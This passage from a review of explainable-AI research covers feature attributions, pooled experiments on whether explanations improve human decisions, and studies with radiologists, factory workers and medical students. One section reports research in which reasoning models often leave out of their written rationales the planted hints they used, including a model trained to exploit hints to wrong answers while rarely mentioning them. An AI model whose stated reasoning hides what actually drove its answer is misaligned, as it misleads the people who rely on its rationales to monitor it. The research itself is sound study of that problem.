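Because dose is the only input, its score must be 30 − 10 = 20 points in both models to satisfy completeness. A doctor might take a score of +20 to mean that a higher dose would raise the predicted risk. That is true for P but false for Q, and the doctor cannot tell from the score which case applies. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the possible models include curves this flexible, then in the worst case no way of using the scores to predict whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the output is better than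 guessing.

The result does not apply to a plain linear model, where an input always pushes the output in the same direction. Nor does it mean that the scores usually mislead. To answer a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. The doctor can enter 60 mg and read off the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues did much the same when they pasted a tag onto the Ferrari image, as did DeGrave and colleagues when they swapped markers between X-rays. Both groups were testing suspicions raised by heatmaps.

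### Written rationales

Researchers also test written rationales by planting a cause, such as a hint, and checking whether the rationale mentions it. They count only the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed to acknowledge the hints. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings its rationales mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

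A model may be able to use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, therefore made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. It reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the rationales then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. So an auditor learns little when a rationale omits a simple influence, such as an opinion the user has stated. The omission is much better evidence that the model did not use the influence if using it would take many steps of reasoning.

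## Controlled experiments with lay participants, and the pooled results

Randomized experiments are the most direct test of whether explanations help people decide. Dozens have compared explanations with predictions alone, many of them using students or people recruited online. Several researchers have pooled the results.

### The averages

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to pool these experiments and covered nine articles. Haag later collected 27 articles, which report 33 studies. Both analyses cover classification tasks, where people choose among fixed answers, and exclude experiments that test the same people under several conditions, because practice under one could affect performance under the next. Since the tasks differ, the researchers express each result as a standardised mean difference,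 which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, with and without explanations, to see whether people working with a model do better than the people or the model alone.

| Comparison | Analysis | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
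| Prediction with explanation, against no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Prediction with explanation, against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction only | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction only | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | Haag | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
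| Person with model, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with model, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person from the group with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the prediction-only group about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For a difference of 0.52, the figure is about 64%. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would mean roughly one more right decision in every 100.

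A single experiment will usually miss a gain that small. By the standard formula, researchers need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people in each of their six groups, so they could reliably detect only a much larger benefit. Their failure to find a significant benefit is therefore compatible with Haag's average.

Haag's average may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, which can arise when, for example, researchers drop participants after assigning them to groups or don't describe how they assigned them. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The full average doesn't depend on a few extreme results, though, since removing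 the five most extreme comparisons leaves it at 0.10.

The kind of explanation made little difference. The gain over showing the prediction alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the explanations were post hoc, so Haag could not compare them with interpretable models.

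The two analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. In several experiments, Schemmer and colleagues counted the model's stated confidence as one, whereas Haag allowed it in the prediction-only condition. The analyses share some articles, so their similar estimates do not independently confirm each other. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both large benefits and serious harm.

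Even if the gain of 0.09 is real, it could come entirely from people agreeing with the model more often. Much of the gain in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment probably did. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and explanations lead people to follow 2.5 percentage points more of its predictions, right and wrong alike. They gain 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 points from the correct predictions and lose 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of one point, which is about the size of Haag's average.

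### Against the better of the two

Complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, was rare in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. People with a model usually beat people without one, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the model (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was more accurate (−0.54).

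In one experiment, people did two tasks using the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the model 69%, which was worse than the model alone. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the model 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves.

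Results did not differ significantly between studies that provided explanations and studies that didn't. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the studies also differed in tasks, models and participants. The researchers add that they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help only when combined with something else, such as a certain kind of model.

These figures still give a sense of scale. When the model is better than the person, the two together perform about half a standard deviation worse than the model alone, and explanations recover perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy would then do better to let the model decide. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may reasonably care about other things. In radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth involving people if they prevent a few very serious errors, even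 if average accuracy falls somewhat.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) investigated why explanations add so little, which averages don't show. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model, which is about as interpretable as a model can be. Some saw its formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

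People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. For ordinary apartments, it was better to follow the model, because participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average.

Participants then saw some apartments that the model badly overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not, although the weight that caused the error was on their screens. The result held in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

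The researchers suspected that the numbers were distracting people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before seeing the model, and the harm from showing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the harm returned, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message also moved estimates further below the model's inflated price.

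The researchers had used the same formula to design the three-bathroom apartment. They read the weights and noticed how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and they say this analysis would have been harder with a black box. The interpretable model therefore made it easier to find a fault in the model, although it also made the resulting error harder to notice for a person pricing one apartment. The participants were lay people using one simple model, and estate agents might have noticed the third bathroom without a message pointing it out.

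### More agreement, right or wrong

Showing a formula did not change how often people followed the model on ordinary cases, but other kinds of explanation have had an effect. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on logic questions and book reviews as well as the beer reviews described earlier. Explanations did not add to complementary performance on any of these tasks, but they made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

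Bansal and colleagues deliberately used a model about as accurate as the participants. Earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only where the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together, so agreeing with the model more often was enough to raise accuracy.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested written rationales in the same way. They recruited 320 people to judge either whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied predictions that were about 70% accurate. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationale appeared word by word to encourage participants to read it.

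Neutral rationales significantly increased how often people followed the model, but no style of rationale significantly changed their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only predictions followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. Rationales raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, so people appear to have become worse at telling them apart, which may explain why accuracy did not change significantly. The style meant to be most persuasive slowed people's decisions and raised agreement less than the neutral one, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

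About 30% of participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model, as were 31% of those who also saw neutral rationales. Among those who saw either of the two persuasive styles, 23% or 24% were. This difference could easily be due to chance. Alufaisan and colleagues found a similar pattern with if-then rules. Ten of 100 people beat the model when they saw only its predictions, and four of 100 did when they also saw the rules. But explanations did not increase agreement with the model in that experiment.

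In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose that an explanation can make the same person less likely to accept a model's wrong answer in one way and more likely in another. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with a model's help, with or without feature attributions. They examined how often participants gave up a correct first answer for the model's wrong one. People who found the system more transparent did this less often. But they also tended to think the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up correct answers more often.

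If that account is right, an average effect near zero could result from a benefit and a harm of similar size. However, the researchers randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility afterwards. Part of the link between these feelings and mistakes might therefore be due to something else, such as a participant's general attitude to computers.

### Making people think first

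One response to overreliance is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Jaroslaw Kornowicz describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to ask for the model's recommendation and explanation, or wait before these appeared. This reduced overreliance compared with showing everything at once, but did not improve overall performance. This can happen when people who become more sceptical also reject some good advice.

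In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of overreliance, people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation and its explanation against what they expect to gain. Suppose that reading an explanation takes 30 seconds and raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%. A reader paid a bonus of 10 pence per right answer earns an extra half a penny on average for that effort, while a reader paid a flat fee earns nothing extra.

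These experiments often pay participants a flat fee, however well they do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid $2.50 in their first experiment, Alufaisan and colleagues paid $4, and Marusich and colleagues paid $5. These participants had little financial reason to read carefully, whereas a doctor or lender may have a strong one, which limits how far the results apply to serious decisions.

However, better pay does not reliably solve the problem. Kornowicz offered a bonus of up to £6 for estimating how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. The experiment tested Miller's proposal to show people the evidence for and against each option. One group could open the evidence on each side when they wanted it. Others saw the evidence automatically, with or without a recommendation, or saw only the recommendation. A control group had no help.

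Kornowicz scored each estimate by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the income was above the median and 0 otherwise. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 and earn no bonus. Letting people explore the evidence did not significantly improve their scores, and many engaged with it only superficially.

Kornowicz also cites results that favour Miller's proposal. Le and colleagues found that people classified house prices better when they saw evidence for several options and no recommendation, and that they took no longer to decide. Gajos and Mamykina found that explanations without recommendations improved both decisions and learning. The house-price task used six facts about each case and Kornowicz's used 20, so the results may differ partly because the house-price evidence was easier to absorb. Kornowicz's participants also made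 only four decisions each, so they had little chance to get used to the evidence.

### Rationales that helped with logic

The clearest benefit for lay participants appears in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers had selected the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Some students also saw the model's rationale, reasons written by a human expert, or the probability the model gave to each option.

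| What students saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's rationale outperformed both the other groups and the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the model's answer. Of those points, 16 came from accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Greater trust in the model can't explain the 8 points, because students who only trusted it more would have corrected fewer wrong answers.

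The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of a rationale with the text. Students who saw only the model's answer also had room to improve, since they scored 11.5 points lower than they would have by copying the model every time.

This result is tentative until someone replicates it. Each group had only 20 students, and the researchers report the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that expert-written explanations added no benefit. Newer models may write more useful rationales, but rationales did not help undergraduates judge competition mathematics in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

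The other two experiments by Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. In one, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a rationale or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

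The other puzzle experiment split 100 students into groups of 20. Those who saw a model's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for those without help. Rationales, heatmaps and probabilities made no significant difference. Students with rationales corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, while those with probabilities corrected 37.5%. With groups this small, that gap could be due to chance.

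All three experiments paid students for each correct answer, so payment does not explain why rationales helped with logic and not with puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it is hard to translate a verbal explanation into a spatial pattern, whereas a logic question is already in words. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the rationales and how informative the probabilities were, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

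### People who avoid explanations

Experiments usually show every participant the explanation, but outside the laboratory people can often choose whether to look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used a model's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Some explanations showed that the model penalised borrowers for being female or not White. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit.

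When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that people preferred not to know something that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which supports that interpretation.

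The loan experiment also shows why accuracy is an incomplete measure of decision quality. A participant who overrides a discriminatory recommendation may lose the lender money and still make the better decision. If only repayment were scored, the explanation that led to the override would appear harmful.

In a second experiment, explanations complemented information participants already had and did make their decisions more accurate, but participants undervalued them. According to Chan, participants failed to think through how the explanation would change their decision in each possible case. A useful explanation may therefore have little effect because people don't ask for it.

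### Whether people need feedback

People may also fail to benefit because they never find out when the model was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which of the 74 papers pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each decision. Only ten did so in any condition. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

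This re-analysis also compares performance with the better of the person and the model. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the estimate was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between these two groups of studies was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

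Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how far to trust them. After seeing several mistakes, someone might learn that a model's income predictions are often wrong when its explanation mentions only a person's job, and treat later explanations of that kind as a warning. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who had seen the two-input formula began to make first guesses close to the model's predictions before seeing them, which hints that people learn from what they see of a model.

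The evidence for the idea is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so results in studies with feedback may have been better for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They still describe their findings as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

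Two of the experiments already described, by Marusich and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, are evidence against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful. In both, the researchers told all participants after every decision whether they had been right, and assigned explanations at random among them. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment.

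Participants may have seen too few wrong predictions to learn what a bad explanation looks like. Marusich and colleagues gave each person 20 decisions after a short practice, with a model that was right about 70% of the time, so each participant saw around six wrong predictions. In the income task that Alufaisan and colleagues used, participants made 50 decisions with a model that was right about 84% of the time, so they saw around eight. Whether a student passes also depends on many things that are not in the record, so a wrong prediction may reveal nothing about the reasoning behind it. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback teaches people less when outcomes are noisy or useful information is missing.

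They also note that most studies report only average accuracy over a whole session, which would hide late improvement. In three studies for which they had data on every decision, participants learned over time to agree with a better-performing model, but only when given informative signals. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary explanations and feedback independently, give people many more decisions, and compare the groups on the last decisions.

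### Tasks that nobody could solve

Berger and colleagues cite a different criticism by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, who argue in a 2025 paper that many experiments give even an ideal participant too little information to identify the correct response. Hullman and her coauthors think such experiments cannot justify the pessimistic conclusions about human bias that researchers have drawn from them.

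Suppose a participant sees a defendant's age and criminal record, along with a model's prediction that the defendant will be rearrested. The participant doesn't know how often the model is right or how often people with similar records are rearrested. Without those facts, nobody can work out whether to accept the prediction. But if the participant rejects it and the defendant is rearrested, the researchers may count this as underreliance.

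Researchers can avoid this by telling participants how accurate the model is, showing them typical cases with known outcomes, and stating how they will score each kind of mistake. They can then compare participants with an ideal reasoner who has the same information, instead of with perfect accuracy. Some of the experiments above did part of this. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants ten apartments with their real prices before the main task. But the researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no real price, and they could only measure how far participants moved away from a prediction that was clearly too high.

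The criticism weakens the claim that people use explanations badly, but it doesn't show that explanations work, because the experiments it applies to can't reveal either good or bad use. It also doesn't apply to every disappointing result. The LSAT questions and the visual puzzles both contained everything needed to find the right answer, so an ideal participant would have scored 100% on either. Yet rationales helped students only with the LSAT questions.

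## Controlled experiments with doctors and other skilled workers

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew little about the task. A radiologist with years of experience reading X-rays can judge whether a rib highlighted in a heatmap matters. Skilled workers might therefore gain more from explanations than students or people recruited online do.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

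*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest benefit, from an experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for faulty circuit boards. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 pictures of boards, with a picture of a fault-free board for comparison. All the workers saw a model's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a fault-free one.

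Only 28 of the 200 boards were faulty, so a worker could have been right 86% of the time by passing every board. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty boards caught and the share of sound boards passed. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% for workers who saw only the score and 96.3% for those who also saw heatmaps. The median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them, and the average error rate was about a third. Workers took about five seconds per board either way.

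Greater agreement with the model can't explain this result, because workers with heatmaps overruled more of its wrong predictions (96.9%, against 86.4% in the other group) as well as accepting more of its right ones (98.6%, against 93.5%). Their discernment was about 96 points, against 80. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone. However, the model's error rates imply that it missed two faulty boards and rejected three sound ones, so the figures for wrong predictions come from only five pictures.

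Senoner and colleagues then asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the model's score alone and 83.8% with heatmaps. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. These rates imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of clear X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them.

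Much of this gain probably came from radiologists agreeing more often with a model that was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. They accepted 82.1% of its correct predictions with heatmaps and 72.4% without, but they overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions with heatmaps and 57.7% without. Discernment, the acceptance rate for correct predictions minus the rate for wrong ones, hardly changed, at about 33 points with heatmaps and 30 without.

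The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, giving 2,020 assessments. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a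 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

One case was a woman with growths in her liver and spine and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step rationale went through these findings and presented them together as evidence of a melanoma of the eye that had spread.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of cases with this instruction and 75% without it. A radiologist who ignored the reasoning and copied every answer would therefore have scored five points higher than one who copied the bare diagnoses.

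Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the step-by-step rationales from the effect of the advice being right. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the rationales still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the rationales and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, but the rationales had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis drops the cases in which advice made the most difference.

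They attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at judging whether the advice was right, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step rationales, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and a few words with it, depending on whether those words were accurate. The radiologists also accepted right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning contained mistakes, which suggests they were not relying on the reasoning to decide.

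The list of five diagnoses did worse than might be expected, given that doctors make such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. When the model's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses can make people less likely to think of one that isn't on it.

### Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice

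In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. In each of 15 cases, students divided 100 points of probability among five medicines. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. Half also saw the model's reasons. Accuracy here means the probability that a student's final answer gave to the right medicine.

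| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Model wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. Weighting the two differences by how often each situation arises gives the average effect of the explanations:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

That benefit is larger than the average effect in experiments with lay participants, but this calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. The explanations would do more harm than good if a mistake caused by wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful as a mistake prevented by right advice.

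Wrong advice most affected the students who had started with the right answer. When the model contradicted them, the final probability they gave the right medicine was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations also made students more certain of their final answers when the model was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues explain this with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Suppose a student gives medicine B a probability of 30%, and a model that is right 73% of the time recommends it. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the other four medicines, the student should now give B a probability of

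(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 82%.

In their account, a convincing explanation makes the student give the recommendation extra weight. If it doubles the weight, the probability becomes 90%. The increase is the same whether B is right or wrong, because they assume a language model writes equally convincing reasons in both cases.

To test the common suggestion that models should state their uncertainty, the researchers showed some students the model's two best options with a probability for each, and showed others a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt that a probability such as 70% would otherwise raise.

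They also propose giving explanations only to less able students, for whom they calculate a net gain of 4.7 points. They estimate that this would be worth more than explaining everything to everyone, but that doesn't follow from their numbers. Less able students were half the sample, so the average gain across all students would be about 2.35 points, less than the 3.3 from giving everyone explanations.

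*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with a group that saw no explanations. When the explanations were misleading, students' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

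### Text and heatmaps on the same X-rays

Written explanations and heatmaps may mislead people to different degrees. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from a model. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model was right on 70% of them.

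Over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the model was wrong, however, people were right less often with written explanations alone than with heatmaps alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). People agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they saw only written explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

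Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. This is different from whether an explanation is faithful, since a model can describe an X-ray accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Accurate explanations helped when the suggestion was right but did harm when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong and the written explanation was relatively accurate, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation.

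Heatmaps and text together worked best when they accurately explained a right suggestion or poorly explained a wrong one. In those cases, people did 7.1 points better than with text alone. But a doctor can't tell in advance which X-rays those will be, and people did worse on the others, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

On average, participants ranked text explanations first, although these misled them most, and heatmaps last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, when the two were equally accurate. These results are a reason for caution about studies that measure confidence and trust, such as *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, which found that both rose when dermatologists saw explanations.

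### Deliberately biased models

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with an obvious fault. The clinicians had to decide whether a patient's breathing had suddenly failed because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. According to Physician's Weekly, each judged two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one.

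Accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without any help. That gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce this loss.

The explanations made the model's fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Fok and Weld had suggested that heatmaps could expose bad diagnoses in this way, but the explanations did not help the clinicians. Most people noticed similar signs in the dog-breed tests by Adebayo and colleagues, where their job was to judge the model. The clinicians may have paid less attention to such signs because they were trying to diagnose a patient.

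### Whether expertise protects people from misleading explanations

The best-known evidence that expertise protects people comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 623 lay people tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from a model that classified ten of them correctly. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with judging the photographs without the model.

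| What lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people follow the model more often. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant.

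The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% with it. Accuracy rose least with written explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever the explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

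However, the doctors had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw about two and a half wrong predictions on average. At 11.5% accuracy, a doctor working alone would have diagnosed only about 0.3 of those cases correctly. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would also have lost no accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show whether the doctors resisted bad advice or often followed it.

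Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They classed people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the model was right, and found more deferential people among the students than among the doctors. But this measure partly reflects diagnostic skill. Someone who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would, about three-quarters of the time, get all of the two or three cases where the model was wrong wrong too, and so would usually count as deferential. Fewer doctors may have been classed as deferential because they were better at resisting the model, or just because they knew more about skin disease.

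The results do suggest one benefit of written explanations for doctors. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the model. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist. Among lay people, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the model was wrong.

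Other experiments suggest that expertise doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes. The biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues misled clinicians who treated hospital patients. The radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues had an average of 13.5 years' experience but overruled fewer wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps. Radiologists with similar experience in the study by Spitzer and colleagues usually adopted the top diagnosis on a list when it was wrong.

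Khanna and colleagues report that explanations did the most harm to able students who were unsure of themselves. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered the probability these students assigned to the right medicine by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 points for less able students. But the less able students had less to lose, because without explanations they assigned the right medicine a probability of only about 10% in these cases, compared with 22% for the able but unsure students. Able students who were confident lost 5.9 of 18.4 points, or about a third, a similar proportion to the less able students. So the experiment doesn't show that ability makes people more vulnerable in general, but it gives no sign that ability protects them either.

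Expertise also made little difference to how much people gained from heatmaps of circuit boards. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers.

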